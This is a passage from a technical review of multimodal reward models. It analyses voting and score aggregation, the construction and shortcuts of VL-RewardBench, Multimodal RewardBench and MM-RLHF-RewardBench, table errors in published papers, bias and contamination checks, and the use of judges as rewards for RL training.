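R1-Reward gained most on the reasoning pairs of VL-RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. On Multimodal RewardBench, voting raised accuracy on coding by 6.2 points but lowered it on mathematics by 1.8. Most of the benefit came from the first few votes. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, five votes corrected a net eight pairs, and 15 votes corrected a net ten.

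These gains are small compared with what independent verdicts would achieve. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and each new verdict is a fresh, independent attempt. A majority of 15 is right when at least eight are right, which has probability

Σ C(15, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(15−k), for k from 8 to 15, or about 98%.

The real gains are far smaller because the verdicts are not independent. The judge reads the same image with the same weights each time, so if it misreads a detail once, it will probably misread it again.

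A simple example comes close to the published results. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and the judge is right 90% of the time on 80 of them but only 15% of the time on the other 20. One verdict per pair gives 72 + 3 = 75 correct. Taking the majority of 15 verdicts, the judge gets almost all of the 80 right and almost all of the 20 wrong, so accuracy is about 80%. More votes can't raise this, and they make the wrong verdict more likely on the hard pairs.

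Some of the 20 may be mislabeled pairs, where the judge repeatedly picks the better answer but the test counts it as an error. Voting can't correct those errors either.

Zhang and colleagues also counted a pair as correct if any of the sampled verdicts was right. With 15 samples, R1-Reward came close to 100% by this measure, which they take as a sign that it could potentially classify every pair correctly. But because there are only two possible verdicts, 15 random guesses would include the right one with probability 1 − 0.5^15, or 99.997%. The judge in the example above would score about 98%, even though it is usually wrong on a fifth of the pairs.

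The measured gain from voting also depends on how the single verdict is generated. R1-Reward generates it by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, but samples its votes randomly. The table therefore shows the gain over greedy decoding, the usual way of running the judge. The gain over one randomly sampled verdict could be larger or smaller.

### Adding scores instead of counting votes

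A majority vote ignores how strongly each rationale favours the winner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, present DeepSeek-GRM, a text judge with 27 billion parameters that keeps this information. For each question, it writes its own criteria, critiques the answers against them, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. With k samples, the final score of answer i is the sum

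S_i = s_i1 + s_i2 + … + s_ik.

Suppose an image judge used this method on the two descriptions of the hat. In two samples, the critique doesn't mention the wrong colour, and each time A scores 6 and B scores 7. In a third, the critique notes that B describes a blue hat as green, and the scores are 9 and 3. B wins the vote two to one, but A has the higher total score, 21 to 17. Adding scores also makes ties less likely, since 32 samples allow totals from 32 to 320. The answers appear in a new random order for each sample, which reduces position bias.

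Liu and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether a sample's criteria and critique lead to the correct result. They used it as a filter, keeping the half of the samples it rated highest and adding up only those samples' scores. The table shows average accuracy on text benchmarks.

| Method | 1 sample (%) | 8 samples (%) | 32 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
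| Sum after filtering | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

The paper reports that 32 filtered samples score 4.9 points higher than one random sample. Greedy decoding also uses a single output and scores 69.9%, so the practical gain is the improvement over greedy decoding, which is 2.9 points with the filter and 1.1 without it.

Using only the highest-rated of the 32 samples gives 71.5%, slightly better than adding up all of them, so filtering seems to matter more than adding. This is consistent with the samples repeating the same errors, since a filter can sometimes pick out a good critique that most of the other samples contradict.

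Liu and colleagues tested a critic-based model that gained only 0.3 points from eight samples. Its scores hardly changed even though its critiques varied a great deal.

They also claim that sampling can do better than enlarging the model. On RewardBench, 32 samples from the 27-billion-parameter judge matched one output from a 671-billion-parameter version, and eight filtered samples did better than either. Using the smaller model saves memory, but drawing 32 samples doesn't save computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, and 32 × 27 is 864, more than 671. The larger model also uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs even less computation than the 671 figure implies.

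### What the extra computation buys

The next table compares several changes by their effect on VL-RewardBench. The costs are rough and assume outputs of equal length.

| Change | Computation per verdict | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the text stage to MSRL 8B | Unchanged | 7.1 |
| MSRL from 4B to 8B | 2 times | 6.2 |
| Averaging two scoring models | 2 times | 3.5 |
| Scoring model from 7B to 32B | 4.6 times | 3.0 |
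| 15 votes from R1-Reward | 15 times | 4.9 |
| 16 votes from MSRL 8B | 16 times | 1.6 |

(The gain for R1-Reward is 4.9 here because this table uses the average over categories where possible.)

The rows come from different models, so small differences between them mean little. Still, voting takes much more computation for each point gained than the other changes do. Sixteen votes from the 4-billion-parameter MSRL judge take about eight times as much computation as one verdict from the 8-billion-parameter judge, yet the larger judge scores higher on five of the six tests.

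In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained scoring models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and each reached 79.9% on VL-RewardBench. Averaging their scores raised this to 83.4%. Two different backbones probably share fewer errors than two samples from one judge. However, on Multimodal RewardBench the average reached 71.5%, slightly below the better model's 72.6%.

Time and memory matter as well as computation. Samples can run in parallel, so with enough processors 16 votes take little longer than one. A larger model needs more memory even when it produces only one verdict.

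### Longer rationales or more samples

A developer could also spend the extra tokens on one longer rationale. The closest tests from 2026 use models that solve problems or make decisions, not models that judge images.

*TRiMS* (2026) provides evidence for short reasoning. It trains a model to solve mathematics problems in far fewer tokens, then compares it with the original model at equal inference time. The trained model can make more attempts in that time because its reasoning is shorter, and it was more accurate under majority voting at every comparable budget. But the two models had different training, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

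Voting may also help less in pairwise judging than in mathematics. Wrong votes on a mathematics problem can be split among several answers, so the right answer may win with 40% of the votes. A pairwise judge chooses between two candidates, so all wrong votes go to the same one and the right candidate needs more than half.

*Concise-9B* (2026) reports that a higher length limit improved accuracy because more attempts could finish. But when only one of two attempts at the same problem was correct, it was the shorter one in 60% of 387 cases.

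*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tests whether partly finished reasoning is worth continuing. In all but 1 of 178 cases, a fresh start with the same total budget could reproduce anything that a point in the existing reasoning offered. The earlier equal-budget comparisons it reviews favour long chains in some cases and separate samples in others.

Cutting the reasoning too short also does harm. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models to make decisions, a 512-token limit roughly halved the length of the reasoning and reduced accuracy on pairs to 52.9%. Without a length penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but about a third of the outputs failed to finish within 4,096 tokens. A 2,048-token limit improved results on cases that had previously needed little reasoning but worsened them on cases that had needed a lot.

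These results give little support to rewarding every rationale that reaches 2,000 tokens, as DeScore does for its video judge. A direct test would run one judge on the same image pairs with the same total number of tokens, for example as one rationale of 2,400 tokens and as eight of 300, and compare the verdicts.

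## Testing a multimodal reward model

Most published accuracy figures for multimodal judges come from a handful of benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of preference pairs with known labels, and a judge's score is the share of pairs on which it picks the answer labelled as better. The meaning of a score depends on how the benchmark's developers chose the pairs and how a paper averages the results.

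### VL-RewardBench: pairs that small models get wrong

VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs (1,247 in some later counts): 183 on general questions, 749 on hallucination and 318 on reasoning. The general and hallucination pairs come from five existing preference datasets. *VL-RewardBench* had four small vision-language models each judge the pairs from these datasets three times, and kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong by majority vote.

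Choosing pairs this way also picks up mislabeled ones, so people checked every pair. They discarded those with wrong labels, two wrong answers, or two correct answers that differed only in style. This left 932 pairs, about a quarter.

The reasoning pairs came from commercial models' answers to questions in two existing tests, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, and did not go through this filter. The developers paired answers whose word counts differed by less than 10%, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them against the answer key. This left 318 of 1,204 pairs.

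Because of the filter, a judge can score below 50% without being worse than chance on ordinary pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, scores 28.3% because the developers kept pairs it got wrong. A judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes as small models will also score badly, which may explain the 35.9% scored by the model trained on SHP. On randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%, but the best of them averaged 62.5% on the benchmark.

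The filter also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that judges make more errors in perception than in reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs about whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But the error rate on reasoning pairs may be lower because the easy ones were left in.

The developers measured how well annotators agreed on a sample of 100 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.70. If both labels are equally common, this means two annotators agree on about 85% of pairs.

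Another test checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a judge is. Six judges each picked the best of eight answers to MMMU-Pro questions, and the improvement from their picks correlated with their benchmark accuracy at 0.95 for one answering model and 0.91 for another. With only six judges, the 95% interval around 0.91 runs from about 0.40 to 0.99. Some of the benchmark's questions also come from MMMU-Pro, so the correlation might be weaker on other tasks.

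### Multimodal RewardBench: right answers against wrong ones

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, describe a larger set of 5,211 pairs:

| Part | Pairs | Preferred answer | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | The correct one | Three annotators |
| General preference | 654 | The one people prefer, when both are correct or both incorrect | Three annotators |
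| Knowledge | 630 | Correct, with sound reasoning | Answer key, then experts |
| Mathematics | 514 | Correct, with sound reasoning | Answer key, then experts |
| Coding | 582 | Correct code | Existing datasets |
| Safety: social bias | 508 | "Unclear" | Fixed rule |
| Safety: hateful memes | 500 | The correct yes or no | Existing dataset |
| Visual questions | 1,200 | The correct short answer | Answer key |

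Most of these pairs test whether the judge can recognise a correct answer. Only 654 test whether it can tell which of two comparable answers people prefer. Annotators worked on 2,421 of the pairs, and the labels for the other 2,790 come from existing datasets or a fixed rule, although the paper calls the benchmark expert-annotated.

Yasunaga and colleagues made the knowledge and mathematics pairs carefully. They had one model write ten answers to each question, then paired a right answer with a wrong one, so that style would differ less. They dropped the 20% of questions on which all ten answers were right or all were wrong. Experts then removed 40% of the remaining pairs because the right answer rested on flawed reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found such cases very rare in text mathematics.

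Other parts allow shortcuts. In 300 of the coding pairs, the preferred answer is the dataset's own LaTeX source and the rejected one is a model's attempt to reproduce it, so a judge could learn to tell the two styles apart. The bias questions ask, for example, whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and "unclear" is always the preferred answer.

The bias shortcut matters more than the table suggests, because the "safety" column in later papers covers only the bias questions. The released version of the benchmark has 4,711 pairs, 500 fewer than the paper describes, and 500 is exactly the number of hateful-meme pairs. Results in *BaseReward* confirm that the safety column leaves those pairs out. *BaseReward* reports 67.9% over all pairs for a model trained on the R1-Reward data. Weighting the model's seven part scores by size gives the same 67.9% if safety has 508 pairs, but 65.1%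 if it has 1,008.

R1-Reward's 99.6% on safety therefore means that it almost always prefers "unclear" to a guess about somebody's wealth or job. The score does not measure how it handles hate speech. The discriminative model in *BaseReward* scored 42.9%, so it preferred the guess more often than not.

### MM-RLHF-RewardBench: every pair of a question

MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs, from 46 questions. The published percentages imply that 25 of the pairs are about video, so changing one verdict moves the video score by 4 percentage points.

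Papers report both ordinary accuracy, the share of pairs the judge gets right, and strict accuracy, the share of questions for which it gets every pair right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted to act as a judge, scored 82.4% on ordinary accuracy but only 65.2% on strict accuracy. GPT-4o scored 58.2% and 26.0%.

Strict accuracy slightly favours models that output scores, because they are more likely to be right by chance. Three answers to a question form three pairs, so random pairwise judgments are all correct with probability 1/2³ = 1/8. Random scores can produce only 3! = 6 rankings, so they order all three pairs correctly with probability 1/6. With four answers, the probabilities are 1/64 and 1/24.

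The published results are roughly consistent with this. R1-Reward, a pairwise judge, has 80.6% ordinary accuracy and 54.3% strict accuracy. IXC-2.5-Reward, a scoring model, has 71.2% and 50.0%, so it is over 9 points behind on ordinary accuracy but only about 4 behind on strict accuracy. Claude doesn't fit the pattern, since its ordinary accuracy is close to R1-Reward's but its strict accuracy is much higher.

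Many judges were also trained on data that resembles this benchmark. *R1-Reward* makes this point about MM-RLHF-Reward, which came from the same project as the benchmark. The same caution applies to R1-Reward itself, which was trained on all 105,740 pairs of the MM-RLHF data, and to BaseReward, whose training set includes the R1-Reward data.

### Generated images, video and newer benchmarks

GenAI-Bench takes its labels from people's votes on GenAI Arena, a public platform for comparing image and video generators. VideoGen-RewardBench tests judges of generated video on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the text, according to *Omni-Reward* (2025). Wu reports that the pairs of generated images in MJ-Bench cover fit to the text, safety, image quality and social bias.

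Labels for generated images and video record taste more often than correctness, so a judge's score can depend on who voted.

Two newer benchmarks cover other material and leave more room for improvement than the older tests. Multimodal RewardBench 2, the successor to Yasunaga and colleagues' benchmark, includes generated images, and UnifiedReward-Flex scored 69.2% on it. VURB covers long answers about video, and Wei and colleagues' best model scored 63.8% on it.

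Few benchmarks test a generative judge's written reasoning or its ability to follow new criteria, which are two of the main reasons for using one. Wu describes VLRMBench, which covers reasoning steps and critiques as well as final results. *Omni-Reward* argues that existing benchmarks lack a unified way to test whether a judge can apply criteria stated in the prompt.

### Overall and macro accuracy can reverse a ranking

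Overall accuracy counts every pair equally. Macro accuracy averages the category scores. If g, h and r are a judge's scores on the general, hallucination and reasoning pairs of VL-RewardBench, then

overall = (183g + 749h + 318r) / 1,250 and macro = (g + h + r) / 3.

Zang and colleagues report that IXC-2.5-Reward had the highest macro accuracy of any model they compared, at 70.0%. Its overall accuracy was 65.8%, below Gemini 1.5 Pro's 67.2%.

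The VL-RewardBench paper recommends macro accuracy because the categories differ so much in size, and Wang and colleagues report only that measure in *MSRL*. The last column below gives the overall accuracy calculated from their category scores.

| Judge | General (%) | Hallucination (%) | Reasoning (%) | Macro (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label, 4B | 56.6 | 65.4 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
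| MSRL, 4B | 62.4 | 80.5 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| Bare label, 8B | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| MSRL, 8B | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, prompted | 54.6 | 78.9 | 86.7 | 73.4 | 77.3 |

The larger MSRL judge beats Gemini-3-Pro by 2.5 points in macro accuracy but is slightly behind it in overall accuracy. The choice of measure also affects the claim that larger models gain more from MSRL. The method improves on the bare-label judge's macro accuracy by about 9 points at both sizes, but it raises overall accuracy by nearly 12 points for the smaller judge and about 6 for the larger one.

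The category scores may not be comparable between papers. With the official category sizes, R1-Reward's three scores imply an overall accuracy of 77.2%, but its paper gives 71.9%. BaseReward's scores imply 86.1%, but its paper gives 82.2%. If hallucination made up about a third of the pairs instead of 60%, the implied accuracies for both models would be within half a point of the published ones. Zhang and colleagues may have sorted the pairs into categories differently, in which case their macro accuracy is not the same measure as the one in *MSRL*.

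### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark is a sample of all the pairs its developers might have chosen. For a judge with accuracy p on n pairs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n].

With p = 0.75 and n = 1,250, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √0.00015 = 0.024. A judge that scores 75% on VL-RewardBench therefore has an interval of about 72.6% to 77.4%.

Macro accuracy has a wider margin of error because a third of it depends on the 183 general pairs. If accuracy is 75% in every category, the margin is 2.8 points. The margin is 6.3 points for the general category alone, and more than 11 points for a strict accuracy of 80% on 46 questions.

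The difference between two judges' scores is less certain than either score. If each macro accuracy has a margin of error of 2.8 points, the margin for the difference is about 2.8 × √2 = 4.0 points. The 2.5-point gap between MSRL and Gemini-3-Pro is smaller than this, while the 5-point gap between MSRL and BaseReward is larger.

Testing both judges on the same pairs usually reduces this margin, as in the comparison of MSRL's stages. Readers need both judges' verdicts on each pair to calculate the reduced margin, so developers should publish these verdicts.

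### Errors and omissions in the MSRL table

Wang and colleagues report in *MSRL* that their 8-billion-parameter judge averages 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, just ahead of R1-Reward at 80.0%. Their table merges the benchmark's two general parts and two reasoning parts into one column, "Other". It lists R1-Reward at 58.8% in this column and cites the *R1-Reward* paper as the source.

The figures in *R1-Reward* are very different. The judge scored 77.5% on general correctness, 74.0% on preference, 83.1% on mathematics and 79.6% on coding, which average 78.6%. With this value, R1-Reward's mean becomes

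(74.9 + 99.6 + 86.5 + 78.6) / 4 = 84.9%,

which is 4.4 points above MSRL. Even with 16 votes per pair, MSRL reaches only 81.3%.

The same column lists 64.7% for MM-RLHF-Reward, but its four scores average 61.4%. Both wrong values, 58.8 and 64.7, also appear in the table as UnifiedReward's scores for knowledge and safety, so someone probably copied them into the wrong cells. Another entry lists a mean of 63.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its scores average 78.0%.

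The abstract of the published CVPR version by Wang and colleagues does not mention Multimodal RewardBench, and its other figures differ from the preprint's. It reports an improvement from 68.5% to 74.8% on VL-RewardBench, while the preprint reports 66.6% to 75.9%. On GenAI-Bench, it reports 69.2% to 75.4%, while the preprint reports 70.2% to 75.7%. The code page repeats the preprint's figures, and anyone checking them has to write code to convert each benchmark into the required format.

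BaseReward is missing from the table, although it came out the year before. Its macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench is 80.9%, higher than MSRL's 75.9%, with the caution about categories above. Adding it and correcting R1-Reward gives a different picture:

| Judge | VL-RewardBench, macro (%) | Multimodal RewardBench, mean of four columns (%) | Multimodal RewardBench, mean of seven parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
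| Gemini-3-Pro, prompted | 73.4 | 91.1 | 87.4 |
| R1-Reward | 71.4 | 84.9 | 82.2 |
| MSRL, 8B | 75.9 | 80.5 | 73.5 |
| BaseReward | 80.9 | 75.8 | 71.5 |

The last two columns differ because the general and reasoning parts make up half the released pairs but only a quarter of the four-column mean. The bias questions make up 11% of the pairs and another quarter of that mean. MSRL does well on the bias questions and less well on the general and reasoning parts, so it is almost 9 points behind R1-Reward on the mean of seven parts.

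*BaseReward* also mixes two kinds of average in its results. In its table for Multimodal RewardBench, the 72.8% for BaseReward is weighted by the size of each part, while the 71.9% for both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the plain mean of seven parts. BaseReward's plain mean is 71.5%, so it scores lower than both when the same average is used.

It also helps to check whether an improvement is in points or in percent. *BaseReward* claims a 14.2% improvement over the previous best on VL-RewardBench. That percentage is relative to the previous best score of 71.9, and the new score of 82.2 is about 10 points higher.

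### Trained judges and prompted general models

A developer can also prompt a general model to choose between two answers without training it as a judge. The scores of such models on VL-RewardBench have risen from 62.4% for GPT-4o to 66.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 70.9% for GPT-5-mini and 73.4% for Gemini-3-Pro. Stronger general models have since been released, so these scores probably understate what prompting can achieve now.

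Gemini-3-Pro does best where the judge needs to know the answer. It scores 94.2% on the knowledge part of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 72.8% for the 8-billion-parameter MSRL judge. A model that can solve a problem can usually tell which of two solutions is right, and training on preferences does not give a small model knowledge it lacks.

The trained judge does better on the general questions in VL-RewardBench, 75.4% to 54.6%. The labels for these questions depend more on taste, which a judge can learn from examples. However, there are only 183 pairs, and because several judges were trained on related datasets, the result may partly reflect familiarity with how those datasets were labelled.

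The MSRL judge's gains over its backbone, InternVL3.5-8B, follow the same pattern. The full training method adds 23.2 points on VL-RewardBench but only 4.7 on Multimodal RewardBench, where the prompted backbone already scores 75.8%.

For generated images and video, the MSRL judge beats a prompted GPT-4o by 16 to 18 points on each of three tests. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the table has no results for Gemini-3-Pro on these tasks, so the results don't show that a trained judge still beats a newer prompted model.

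### Checks to run on a new judge

**A developer should run every pair of responses in both orders** and report how often the verdict changes. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 65% of pairs, wrong in both on 15%, and changes its verdict on 20%. Its average accuracy is 65 + 20/2 = 75%, the same as that of a judge that is right in both orders on 75% of pairs and wrong in both on the rest. UniRM changed its verdict on as many as 29.89% of pairs, but Zhang and colleagues give no such figure for R1-Reward. The VL-RewardBench procedure takes a majority vote over five runs in random order, which reduces the effect of position bias but also hides it.

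A test should vary whether the better answer is the longer one. In VL-RewardBench, the preferred answer is longer about half the time, so always choosing the longer answer would score about 50%. A judge can still have a length bias that the overall score hides. For example, a judge that is right 85% of the time when the better answer is longer and 65% when it is shorter would score 75% on a balanced test. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for the two groups. RM-Bench, a text benchmark, goes further by including pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style.

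A correction for length needs testing too. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues tried dividing each score by log(length + 1) and found no improvement. One possible reason is that this favors longer answers when scores are negative, which is normal because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. For example, a score of −2 becomes −0.83 for a 10-token answer but −0.43 for a 100-token answer.

A developer can rerun the test with each image replaced by a blank one, or by an image from another question, to see how well a judge can predict the labels from the answers alone. On Multimodal RewardBench, a judge that saw no images, always chose "unclear" on the bias questions and guessed on everything else would average 62.5% over the four columns in *MSRL*. The caption test in the *MSRL* supplement does not replace this check, because the captions describe the images.

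**Test pairs are worth checking for overlap with the training data.** R1-Reward was trained on 100,000 pairs from four of the five datasets that supplied VL-RewardBench's general and hallucination pairs. Those four datasets hold 182,627 pairs in total, so a random sample of 100,000 would include about 55% of any test pairs taken from them. Zhang and colleagues don't mention removing test pairs when they describe how they built the training set.

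A reward model can learn patterns specific to a dataset even if its training and test sets share no identical pairs. Some of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs come from RLAIF-V. This may partly explain why the *BaseReward* model trained on RLAIF-V scored roughly 30 points higher in that category than models trained on text. Retraining without RLAIF-V and then testing on the pairs taken from it would show how much of the lead comes from this shared source.

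The MSRL judge has a similar advantage on video. Its training data includes pairs from ShareGPTVideo, which also supplies the video-understanding test on which the judge scores 85.5%. This makes the comparison with GPT-4o, which scores 54.7%, unfair. The comparison with the judge's matched baselines is fair because they share the advantage.

**Repeated runs.** Repeating training and evaluation shows how much the results vary, since a judge that samples its output can give different verdicts on the same pair, and two training runs can produce different judges. In *BaseReward*, two scoring models that seem to share a backbone and training data scored 79.9% and 80.9% on VL-RewardBench, 90.6% and 91.8% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, and 72.6% and 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench. The same model's score can differ more between papers. On generated video from GenAI-Bench, *MSRL* lists UnifiedReward-Think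 at 82.3%, while the paper on UnifiedReward-Flex lists it at 80.3%.

Models must also be compared using the same number of votes. GPT-4o's macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 60.3% with one judgement per pair to 62.7% with seven. Going from one judgement to five lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen2-VL-72B and 2.6 points for Molmo-72B. Both score below 50%, so voting mostly reinforces their wrong verdicts. The benchmark's published results use five votes, while R1-Reward's main result uses a single output, so part of any gap between them may come from the different number of votes.

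## Using the judge to train other models

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output the policy samples, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two outputs. A developer therefore has to decide what to compare each output with and how to convert the results into numerical rewards.

### From a verdict to a reward

Suppose a policy writes four descriptions of the hat photograph. One is accurate and detailed, one is accurate but brief, one gives the hat the wrong colour, and one leaves the hat out. The table shows three ways to reward them, with the resulting GRPO advantages in brackets.

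| Reward | Detailed | Brief | Wrong colour | No hat | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss against a fixed reference | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 4 |
| Wins within the group | 3 (+1.34) | 2 (+0.45) | 1 (−0.45) | 0 (−1.34) | 6 |
| Probability of beating a fixed reference | 0.80 (+1.52) | 0.45 (+0.27) | 0.15 (−0.80) | 0.10 (−0.98) | 4 |

With a fixed reference, the judge compares each description with the same reference, perhaps one from a stronger model. This takes one judgement per output, or two to cover both orders. The developer also needs a reference for every prompt. Here only the detailed description beats the reference, so training treats the brief but accurate one as no better than the two with mistakes.

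If the reference is too strong, the policy learns little. A reference that wins 95% of independent comparisons beats all eight outputs in a group 66% of the time, which makes every advantage in that group zero. The same problem occurs once the policy has improved enough to win almost always.

In within-group comparison, the judge compares each description with the other three, and the description's reward is its number of wins. This distinguishes all four, but the number of judgements grows with the square of the group size. Running each comparison in both orders to cancel position bias doubles the number of judgements.

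The wins in a group always add up to the same total, so the average reward stays constant even as the policy improves, and a developer can't use it to track progress. If the judge instead compares each response with a fixed reference, the average reward is the policy's win rate, which should rise during training.

The last row of the table uses the judge's probability for the new description's label instead of a win or loss. The brief description gets a positive advantage, although it would still lose to the reference. A judge that outputs only a label provides this probability in a single token. After a written rationale, the probability is usually close to 0 or 1, because the rationale already contains the verdict. In that case, a developer can average over several rationales or train the judge to output a separate confidence score.

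### Rewards for answers about images

Wang and colleagues evaluated the MSRL judges on preference benchmarks, and the R1-Reward results described so far also come from such benchmarks. These results don't show how well the judges train other models. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues tested this for R1-Reward and their own scoring model.

The model being trained was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using GRPO for one epoch with eight outputs sampled per prompt. The prompts covered perception, charts and reasoning, all with known answers, so a simple rule could also supply the reward. R1-Reward compared all 56 ordered pairs in each group, and each output's preference scores were added up. BaseReward needed only eight passes per group.

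| Test | Before training | R1-Reward | Rule | BaseReward | BaseReward and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 43.1 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
| MMBench, general | 77.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| MMStar, general | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
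| V*, fine visual detail | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-Wild, conversation | 82.3 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WildVision, conversation | 48.4 | 51.4 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| MathVista, mathematics | 61.8 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Mean of the nine rows | 58.3 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 61.0 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, R1-Reward is slightly ahead of BaseReward on MMBench and MathVista, although they write that BaseReward beat it on every benchmark. The average difference is 0.8 points, and there is only one result per reward, so a repeat could easily give a smaller difference. BaseReward also learned from 2.8 million pairs, 14 times as many as R1-Reward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a score is a better reward than a written verdict.

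The difference in cost is clearer. With R1-Reward, the training run spent much of its time waiting for verdicts.

The rule alone improved the mathematics and hallucination scores but worsened both conversation scores. Both reward models improved conversation but worsened mathematics. Combining BaseReward with the rule gave the best or equal best result on eight of the nine rows. The combination gives 1 to an answer that exactly matches the key and σ(score) to any other answer, where score is BaseReward's output.

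Combining the rule with BaseReward may help partly because the rule gives all eight outputs the same reward when they all fail. BaseReward can rank those outputs, so the policy can still learn from them. BaseReward can also give partial credit to a right answer in an unexpected format.

But the formula depends on the absolute level of the scores, which is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but σ(score) would be almost 1 for every wrong answer and the rule would have no effect. Even without a shift, a wrong answer with a score of 4 receives 0.98. A developer who copies the method should check the range of the scores first.

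### An experiment that favours generated verdicts

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Generative RLHF-V*, reached the opposite result. Their judge reads two answers, writes the principles people would use to choose between them, reasons about each answer, and gives each a score. In training, the judge earns +1 if the preferred answer gets the higher score and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a mistake. The judge learned better when it wrote its own principles than when it picked them from a prepared set.

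The judge then trains a policy by comparing the policy's answers in pairs within each group. Across four vision-language models and seven benchmarks, this improved performance by 18.1%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Zhou and colleagues describe as usually based on score-only reward models. They also report that their method raised 2- and 3-billion-parameter models to the level of 7-billion-parameter models.

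Larger groups of answers improved results, nearly linearly over a certain range. Removing either the judge's reinforcement learning or the grouped comparisons eliminated the benefit. However, doubling a group from four answers to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28, so the amount of judging grows much faster than the improvement.

Zhou and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) changed both the judge and the way its verdicts became rewards, so the 12.8-point gap between the two improvements compares a whole system with a baseline. The strength of that baseline also affects the gap, since two scoring models trained on the same 200,000 pairs have differed by 20 points on VL-RewardBench.

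In both *BaseReward* and *Generative RLHF-V*, the researchers' own reward model performed best. A fair test would train a scoring model and a generative judge from the same backbone on the same pairs, then use each to train the same policy with equal computation.

Some researchers doubt that small multimodal models can gain much from such rewards. For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model sample eight answers to each prompt, ranked the answers with different reward signals, and used the rankings for DPO. They concluded that broad self-improvement was unrealistic for small multimodal models at the time, because the models had limited capacity and most reward models had been trained on narrow datasets. The modest gains of the 3-billion-parameter model in *BaseReward* are consistent with that conclusion, though the combined reward improved every score.

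### When a rule could supply the reward

Most comparisons change the reward and the prompts together, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated their effects in *Where and What to Reward?*. Each run of their text-only experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, with the same algorithm and no KL penalty. The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter scoring model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

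| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 (%) | AIME (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mostly science | Model that checks answers | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mostly science | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
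| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation. When the policy trained on mathematics prompts, replacing the rule with the reward model made little difference to either ability. Training on chat prompts, which have no answer key, improved conversation the most and also brought most of the gain in mathematics.

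With scores corrected for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still reached 77.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 62.8% for the model trained on mathematics with a rule-based reward, so longer answers don't fully explain the conversation gains. But a language model graded both conversation tests, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences that the grader and the reward model share.

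When half the prompts were mathematics and half were chat, using the rule for the mathematics half raised MATH500 from 78.6% to 81.0% but lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 54.0% to 46.5%. In *BaseReward*, combining the rule with the reward model improved both abilities, perhaps because the reward model still scored every answer that failed the rule.

### Rewards for image generators

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many steps. *OneReward* (2025), a paper on generators that redraw a masked part of an image, describes how the ReFL method trains such a model with a score. ReFL runs the generator to a randomly chosen late step and predicts the finished image from there. A reward model scores the prediction, and the gradient of that score passes back through the step to the generator's weights. This works at late steps because images already score differently by then, even though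 they still contain some noise.

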